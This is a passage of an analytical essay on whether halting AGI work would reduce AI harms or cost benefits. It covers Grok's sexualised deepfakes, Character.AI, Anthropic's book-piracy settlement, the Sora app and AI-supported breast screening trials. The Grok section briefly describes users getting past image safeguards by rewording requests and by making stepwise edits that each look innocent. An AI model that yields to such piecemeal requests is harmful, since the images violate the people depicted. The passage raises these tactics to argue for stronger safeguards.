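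The 75% in the table is illustrative but plausible. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though people can click a link without checking the claim, or check it in other ways. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. If people check less as models become more reliable, each remaining error will do more damage.

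The last row of the table matters for the proposal to halt AGI work because a halt on training new models wouldn't stop people from using the existing ones. If use quadrupled anyway, the old model would produce twice as many unchecked errors as its successor. A halt would reduce errors only if it kept use below 2 million answers, half of what the new model would attract. That is more likely if people adopt AI mainly because it keeps getting better than if they adopt it because it is free and built into their phones and search engines.

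More checking would reduce the total whichever model people use. With the new model in the table, the share left unchecked would have to fall from 75% to 37.5% to bring errors back to 75,000. Software can do much of the checking for citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Zhao and colleagues expect similar tools to help in science if publishers adopt them, because a reference either exists or doesn't. They are much less hopeful about claims in government reports or doctors' notes, which have no comparable index.

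## Four cases: Grok's images, Character.AI, copied books and the Sora app

Evidence about what a company could have done to prevent errors comes mainly from case reports, because error counts rarely include that information. The four cases here involve sexual deepfakes, injury to young users, copyright and low-quality content.

All four cases became notorious, so they can't show how common such harms are or how a typical company behaves. If a company found in testing that its image editor undressed people and quietly dropped it, there would be no case to report. Whether a halt to AGI work would have helped is also a matter of judgment, since nobody can observe the same companies under a halt. But one case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that only better models can reduce the harm.

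### Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for editing real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children.

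Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of these images were sexualised.

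| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, picked at random |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The estimates differ partly because CCDH included men and children and used a broad definition that covered any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. Neither total is the number of victims, since one woman could appear in hundreds of pictures.

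The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and ages are often hard to judge in AI-made pictures. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is too strong, because the figure is a central estimate and some swimwear pictures may not meet the legal definition.

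Even the lower estimates are very large. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos and still pictures are not directly comparable, but users had to seek out the forum, whereas Grok often posted its pictures under the victim's own photo.

### What reduced the flood

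X first limited the feature to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). The idea was that users with card details on file are easier to identify, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims did not consider this a solution. On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing.

After these limits took effect, Grok's public account ignored most requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, Conger and colleagues found. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also reports that the account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters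 tested Grok after the changes and found that it sometimes produced such images even when they told it that the person had not consented.

Many of the earlier images also stayed online. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image.

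X could have acted sooner with simple tools. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit, collected requests that users had sent to Grok. According to CIR's *Grok’d*, more than half contained similar or repeated wording. A filter for a few dozen phrases could therefore have stopped many of them, though users would have found new wording. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of requests on X, describes a harder problem, in which users alter a photo in small steps that each look innocent. It recommends that safeguards consider the original photo, any reference pictures and the combined effect of all the edits.

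That requires AI that can interpret pictures, which already existed. Conger and colleagues used one model to find the images that contained women and another to find the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. xAI could have run a similar check before Grok posted anything. The check would have made mistakes and might have blocked some holiday photos, but xAI didn't have to wait for a better model.

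Understaffing may explain part of the failure. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, although it had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Vergnolle also found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". X also had a reason to tolerate the surge. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

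### The law on sexual deepfakes

The United States already had a law against such images. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. It became law on 19 May 2025 but gave platforms another year to set up a way for victims to request removal, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Platforms must now remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The penalty for a platform is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

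The removal rule was therefore not yet in force during the Grok episode, and it would have given victims only weak protection. A victim has to find the picture before requesting its removal. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute during the surge, or about 547,000 in 48 hours. A new edit of the same photo isn't an identical copy, so the victim would have to make a new request. The Act also defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, which probably excludes many of the bikini pictures.

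Britain goes further, because it had already banned sharing intimate deepfakes and since 6 February 2026 has also banned creating or requesting them. The regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. But in its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate illegal images that people made privately with the standalone version of Grok.

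According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers were due to test Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March. The latest update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), from 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, which X had since fixed. That fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding on the deepfakes. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

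Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He cited X as a company that had changed its behaviour, and said Ofcom didn't know what Grok had done until it investigated. The timing supports some of this, since X announced its broader limits two days after the investigation opened. But regulators in several countries, victims and the press were also pressing X by then, so nobody can tell how much credit Ofcom deserves.

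The last and strictest rule is an EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies that offer image tools must build in safeguards against this, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their services.

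This is close to the release standard that some harms-first critics want, because it applies before anyone makes a picture. It will be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and would rather regulators enforce the existing Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened its own investigation of Grok in January. The two approaches are compatible, but the point about enforcement is good. X made its main changes within 16 days of the feature's arrival, while the official cases have taken most of a year.

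Stopping AGI research in December 2025 would not have prevented any of this. xAI already had the image editor and could have kept it running without training any more models. Moving some staff to the safety team would have helped more, given its size, and a rule against releasing the feature untested would have helped most. The race to build AGI may be partly to blame, because it gives companies a reason to chase users and investors. Vergnolle thinks xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. But the makers of nudify apps also want users and money, and they aren't trying to build AGI.

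### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. It let people chat with AI characters, many of which other users had designed. Some were fictional heroes, and others acted as friends or romantic partners. The service was popular with teenagers.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed a product that children would become attached to, and had not got her son help when he wrote about suicide. Other families also sued, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023.

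The defendants argued that a chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. No court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Suicide usually has several causes, and a lawsuit presents one side's account of them, so these cases are better evidence of missing safeguards than of how many deaths chatbots cause.

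When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide helpline. Two months later it announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. But in 2025 the campaign group ParentsTogether Action had adults test the service through accounts registered to children, and they recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The testers were looking for harmful content, so an ordinary teenager would probably have encountered less of it, but the restricted model plainly wasn't keeping it out.

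In November 2025 Character.AI gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors and barred under-18s from it. Teenagers could still use the app for other things, such as making stories and videos. The ban depends on knowing who is under 18, and some teenagers will lie about their age. It also came more than a year after the first lawsuit. Still, it is a much more direct remedy than trying to foresee every dangerous conversation, and it required no advance in AI.

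Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale. Character.AI said in its announcement of the auction that the service will continue and that user data will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

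The bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on liability. A family that sues now may find little money left, while the product continues under a new owner. Compulsory insurance would partly solve this, as it does for cars, because the insurer pays when the company can't.

Character.AI also comes closest, of these four cases, to testing what a halt would do. In August 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI then largely stopped building its own large models because of the cost, and relied more on other developers' models. Campaigners found the 669 harmful interactions a year later, so the product was still unsafe for children after the company had stopped competing to build more capable models. One company's exit isn't an industry-wide halt, and Character.AI could still use models that others had built. But existing models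 would have stayed available under a general halt too.

A lawsuit against OpenAI better supports the other side. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week so that it could launch GPT-4o before a Google event. If a court finds this true, competition between frontier developers contributed directly to the failure. Even then, a minimum period of testing before release would be the fitting remedy. A halt to research would have prevented the rival launch, but it would also have prevented GPT-4o.

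### Copied books

Anthropic built a digital library of books to train its Claude models. It bought many printed copies, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections. In August 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company on behalf of authors whose books it had copied.

In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled on each of these acts separately. American law allows people to copy a work without permission if the copying is fair use, which depends partly on whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But he ruled that fair use did not cover keeping pirated copies in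 a permanent library, even if the company later used some of them for training.

That left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. The class covered about 482,000 books, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files.

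The settlement paid the affected authors for the original copying of their books, which no improvement to Claude could have done. Developers can filter a model's output to help with a related complaint, that models sometimes reproduce protected text.

The payment was also limited to books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which left out many foreign and self-published authors. Alsup's ruling leaves companies a cheap, lawful alternative, which is to buy one copy of each book and scan it. Authors get a share of $3,000 for each book Anthropic pirated but nothing for those it bought second-hand. For authors to share in the value of the models, legislators would have to require licences, since this ruling doesn't.

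Other courts have reached different conclusions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled in a case that the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers had brought against Meta. Meta won, but Chhabria said this was because the writers had made the wrong arguments. He thought that training on books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can produce endless competing works and so destroy the market for the originals. On that theory, better models make the harm worse, because a good imitation of a romance novel might take many more sales from the novel's author than a clumsy one would.

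Britain's High Court rejected most of Getty's case against the image company Stability AI in November 2025. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court came close to the opposite view in a case over nine German songs, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying. These were all lower-court rulings, so appeals may change them. For now, a company can't assume that a practice lawful in California is also lawful in Munich.

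Halting AGI work now would do little for authors whose books have already been used to train a model, since companies could keep selling that model. It would protect authors whose work has not yet been copied, but so would requiring companies to license books. An earlier halt might have prevented some of the copying, since developers wanted millions of books to build larger and more capable models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors did not force the company to slow down. Days before agreeing to settle, it had announced that investors were putting in $13 billion. Without the prospect of more capable models, investors might have offered less, and the authors might have had more trouble collecting.

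### The Sora app

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description, got a short video, and scrolled through a feed of videos others had made the same way. They could also put their own faces in the videos. Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, the week before.

OpenAI's announcement described worries about addiction and "sloptimized feeds" as "top of mind", according to *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (O'Brien, 2025). The company promised to ask users regularly about their wellbeing, let them adjust what they saw, and favour posts by friends over posts by strangers. Jose Marichal, a political scientist O'Brien interviewed, worried that AI-generated videos could dominate what people see online and leave them either believing everything or trusting nothing. OpenAI's measures might make a feed less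 addictive, but they don't address that concern.

Critics also thought OpenAI's six-second videos were at odds with the promises of AGI and cures for diseases it had used to raise money. Griffin (2025), in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, complained that OpenAI and Meta had "seemingly delayed their mission". He also took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign that larger models were no longer bringing large gains. The models of 2026 have since contradicted that, but his complaint about priorities doesn't depend on it.

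Sam Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". He added that it was nice to make people smile along the way, and that he hoped to earn some money towards the cost of computing power.

The reply is partly reasonable, since many companies fund research by selling something less ambitious. But Altman was describing research effort, and a popular video app uses a lot of computing power even if hardly any researchers work on it. Every video a user requests takes time on chips that could be training a model or serving paying customers.

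That conflict helped to end the app. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after the launch. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company wanted to free computing power for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had warned staff against "distracting side quests". A $1 billion deal with Disney fell through because of the closure. Sora had also lost much of its audience by then. It had topped Apple's App Store at first, but its downloads later plummeted.

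The demand for more capable models helped to justify the Sora app, a source of low-quality content, and later helped to shut it down. The immediate reason for the shutdown was commercial, since OpenAI wanted the chips for products it could sell to businesses. Those products run on the same frontier models that OpenAI regards as steps towards AGI, so its commercial aim is hard to separate here from its pursuit of AGI.

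A halt to AGI work could have prevented Sora or prolonged it. OpenAI might never have launched a video app if it had not been trying to pay for AGI. If the halt had come after the launch, the company would have had spare chips and a stronger reason to earn money from its existing products, so Sora might have lasted longer. The computing power freed by the halt could have gone into making more videos rather than repairing present harms.

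After Sora closed, people could still make slop with other companies' tools. The platforms where people watch it could limit its spread, whether or not anyone was building AGI.

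## Trials of AI in early cancer detection

Early cancer detection is the main example in the benefits argument, and the evidence for it is unusually good in breast cancer. Swedish researchers ran a randomised trial with more than 105,000 women and published its final results in January 2026. The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers with less work. Whether patients need further AGI research to get that help depends on what kind of software the radiologists used.

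### How breast screening works

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every year or every few years to women without symptoms, usually starting at 40 or 50, so that doctors can treat tumours early. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20% to 40% among the women invited, though researchers still dispute the size of the effect.

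Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. This finds more cancers but doubles the labour, and the vast majority of mammograms are normal (*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026). Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so they have a practical reason to want software to do some of the reading.

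Even two radiologists reading the same mammogram miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. These cancers are often aggressive, so their rate is an important measure of how well a screening programme works. Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31% of cases.

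Screening can also do harm. A false positive means more tests, and often weeks of worry, for a woman who doesn't have cancer. Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms. The woman may then have surgery that cannot help her, and neither she nor her doctor will ever know it was unnecessary.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial is called MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. They then followed both groups for two years.

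In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists still decided which women to recall for more tests.

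The table's final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, summarises the earlier results on detection and workload.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
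| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | – |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, out of all those found at screening or in the next two years. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. Specificity was the same in both groups, so the extra cancers were found without more false positives.

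Screening with AI found about one extra cancer for every 700 women, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain (p = 0.002). It also cut the number of readings by 44%, from the 2,000 that double reading takes for every 1,000 women to about 1,100.

### The interval-cancer result

The result for interval cancers is much less certain. The AI group had 82 and the other group 93, or about one fewer for every 4,800 women screened. Gommers and colleagues calculate that the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

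MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%. The upper limit was 18%, so it passed narrowly. This is good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a big increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't prove that AI prevents any. Lund University promises "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and reports the 12% fall without mentioning that it could be due to chance.

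The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Forty-three were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group, and 38 were large, compared with 48. This pattern is encouraging because screening most needs to catch aggressive and large cancers, but the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The rates imply that radiologists using AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Chance aside, the other 60 or so must be cancers that would not have been diagnosed within two years under double reading. Later screening would have found some of them at a more advanced stage, and those women may benefit a lot from early treatment, but other women may have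 had cancers that would never have harmed them.

The improvement in sensitivity has the same ambiguity, because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any overdiagnosed ones. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, because screening found more cancers. Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the higher detection rate and is not separate evidence of benefit.

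### Deaths and overdiagnosis

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez notes. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra cancers suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI mainly finds abnormal cells that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue, many of which never will. But an invasive tumour can also be overdiagnosed if it grows too slowly to ever cause harm.

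A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason for caution. It added Transpara to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women, and the software found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. Nine were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The software also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is hard to treat. Nine cancers are too few to settle the question, and some slow-growing cancers eventually kill. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if part of the gain were overdiagnosis, though the smaller number of aggressive interval cancers in MASAI is evidence against this.

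Screening saves lives, so finding more cancers early probably saves a few more. Nobody can work out how many from detection rates alone, because the number depends on which extra cancers the software finds. Measuring deaths directly would take many more years.

The results may not apply everywhere either. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would have no second reading to eliminate, though AI might improve detection more there.

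### Other studies of breast screening

Most other large studies also found that AI raises detection, but their designs are weaker. In Germany, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women and chose whether to use AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. That choice weakens the comparison, because the radiologists may have used AI in different circumstances or for different women.

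Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI's detection result with two studies in which AI and radiologists read the same mammograms. On average, AI increased the number of cancers detected by 13%, but the range was from 17% fewer to 55% more, so the result doesn't confirm that AI helps in general. Five non-randomised studies gave a more precise estimate of a 22% increase. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that bias could produce this pattern, and base their conclusions mainly on MASAI.

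*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as an extra reader of mammograms in Scotland. Two radiologists first read the mammograms of 10,889 women in the ordinary way and found 106 cancers. The software then flagged 1,345 women whom they had not recalled. Radiologists looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. Most of these second looks took less than 30 seconds. In a simulation, a combined approach, in which the software also replaced some second readings, cut the amount of reading by up to 31%. The study was limited by technical problems: the software could not read about a tenth of the mammograms it received, and a computer fault kept the images of nearly 5,000 other women from reaching it.

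AI can also help choose which women need a better test. An MRI scan finds more tumours than a mammogram but is too expensive to offer everyone, as Gudmundsson (2026) explains in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women at high risk from nearly 60,000 with normal mammograms. High-risk women who had an MRI were over five times less likely than those who did not to have a cancer that screening failed to catch early, according to Hall (2026) in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Much of this benefit came from the MRI itself, while AI made the scans affordable by limiting them to a small group. Khusainov (2026), writing for the Russian site Medical Insider, adds that the effect on deaths is unknown and that regulators have not yet approved the software for routine use.

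England began a much larger trial on 23 November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and will cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started. Because the trial is more than six times the size of MASAI, it could give a much clearer answer on interval cancers if it follows the women for long enough.

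### What a screening programme might save

Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, modelled what would happen over 50 years to 10,000 women if software replaced one of the two radiologists. In the model, the change saved about 316,000 Singapore dollars and added 15.9 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. That is an average of about 14 hours per woman, but nearly all of the gain would go to the few women whose cancer was found earlier.

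Using the software without a radiologist in the first reading produced larger health gains, but it cost $1.35 million more than double reading and raised false positives from 1,761 to 4,097. The model's results therefore support keeping a radiologist involved.

The projected saving depends more on specificity than on any other input. Goh and colleagues assumed that AI with a radiologist would correctly clear 96.8% of women without cancer, against 95.4% for double reading. MASAI found no such difference. A programme with MASAI's results would still save radiologists' time, but it could not count on saving money through fewer unnecessary tests.

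### Colonoscopy

Bowel cancer is the other cancer for which Sánchez found good trial evidence. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots during the procedure so the doctor can examine them.

In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The gain in the first trial came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre. Many small adenomas never become cancer, so removing more of them may prevent fewer cancers than the percentages suggest. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

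### Loss of skill and misplaced trust

Doctors who work with such software may get worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, and in these they found an adenoma in 22.4% of patients in the three months after the centres introduced the software, down from 28.4% in the three months before.

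If the software caused that fall, patients would be worse off whenever it was unavailable. But the study only compared one period with another, so a change in the patients or the season might also explain the fall. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasts, and Sánchez found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. The result is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it is weak evidence of a general decline in skill.

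There is also some evidence that doctors trust wrong suggestions. In one experiment, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and even that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment exaggerates the danger in practice, since nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong and no patient's health was at stake.

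In a smaller study, ten British readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that software missed when reading on their own, but only 39% when using the software. This matters for MASAI because a low score there both reassured the radiologist and removed the second reader. However, MASAI measured the combined result of software and radiologists, so its interval-cancer rate already includes any such mistakes. Later results could still be worse than the trial's if radiologists lose skill over many years.

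### Transpara and AGI

MASAI used Transpara, a specialised image classifier that Lehnen and colleagues describe as a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes many small filters across an image. The first layers pick out simple features such as edges and bright specks, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a lump with ragged edges. Developers trained the version used in MASAI on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 from women with confirmed cancer. It produces a risk score and marks on the image.

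Transpara, the AI system used in the MASAI trial, is not generative AI because it can't write text or create images. It has faults, such as missing cancers, but it can't fabricate a court case or make a fake nude image of a classmate. It also isn't a partial version of AGI. The last women enrolled in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, so radiologists read almost all of the trial's mammograms before most people had heard of large language models.

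If AGI work halted, hospitals could therefore keep using this software, and its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, could keep improving it. England could also finish its trial. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in Lund University's announcement that many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and that this requires little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems.

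The usual argument from AI's benefits fails because a person can consistently want every hospital to have cancer-detection software and want OpenAI to stop training larger models. Defenders of AGI work need a medical benefit that specialised systems can't provide. General-purpose models might provide one, but MASAI, a trial of specialised software, is not evidence that they do.

If specialised medical AI has nothing to do with deepfakes, harms-first critics also can't cite deepfakes as a reason to delay it, and a rule that treated all AI alike could lead to preventable deaths.

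### Shared chips, methods and talent

Defenders of AGI work can argue that a halt would slow medical progress even if it left existing products alone, because specialised systems depend on the same chips, methods and people as general ones. This is partly true. Ciurescu and colleagues describe how mammography software began with convolutional networks and later added transformers, the design behind today's language models. Improvements that engineers make for chatbots can therefore carry over to the software radiologists use.

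Another example is Google, which builds both frontier models and a mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested that system on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, but gave slightly more false alarms. A company that hires experts and buys chips for AGI can also use them for medicine.

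Methods already published would remain available during a halt to AGI development, but the halt could help or hinder future work. AGI developers pay for progress in chips, but they also compete with medical companies for those chips and for engineers. If they stopped training larger models, both might become cheaper. Investors might instead lose interest in AI altogether, which would hurt medical start-ups too. The trials can't show which effect would be larger.

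Progress in general AI has also done less for mammography than the reply suggests. Ciurescu and colleagues found no trend in the reported accuracy of software across studies published between 2019 and 2025. Differences between the studies could hide an improvement, but a comparison of two versions of Transpara on the same mammograms found mixed progress. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests that accuracy may be reaching a plateau, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine the software with radiologists.

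Much of the remaining work is in hospitals. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold for flagging cancer. The Scottish researchers had to deal with a computer fault. Trials need years of follow-up, which a larger model can't shorten, but they are cheap by the standards of frontier AI. The English trial's budget is about $13 million, a thousandth of the $13 billion Anthropic raised in a 2025 funding round.

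How much a halt would harm medicine therefore depends on what it covers. A ban on training general-purpose models above a certain size would hardly affect a network trained on a few hundred thousand mammograms. A ban on all advanced AI research, or tight limits on chip sales, could do medicine real harm. So could a narrower halt, if it lasted long enough for medicine to miss out on another invention as useful as the transformer. The shared-inputs reply is a weak argument against having a halt at all, though it is a good reason to draft one carefully and exempt medical research.

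## What general-purpose AI adds to specialised systems

Transpara can read a mammogram, but it can't help with a rash or a drug interaction. Building a specialised system usually takes thousands of examples, and many tasks are too rare or varied for that. The benefits argument is therefore stronger if general-purpose models do useful work that no specialised system does.

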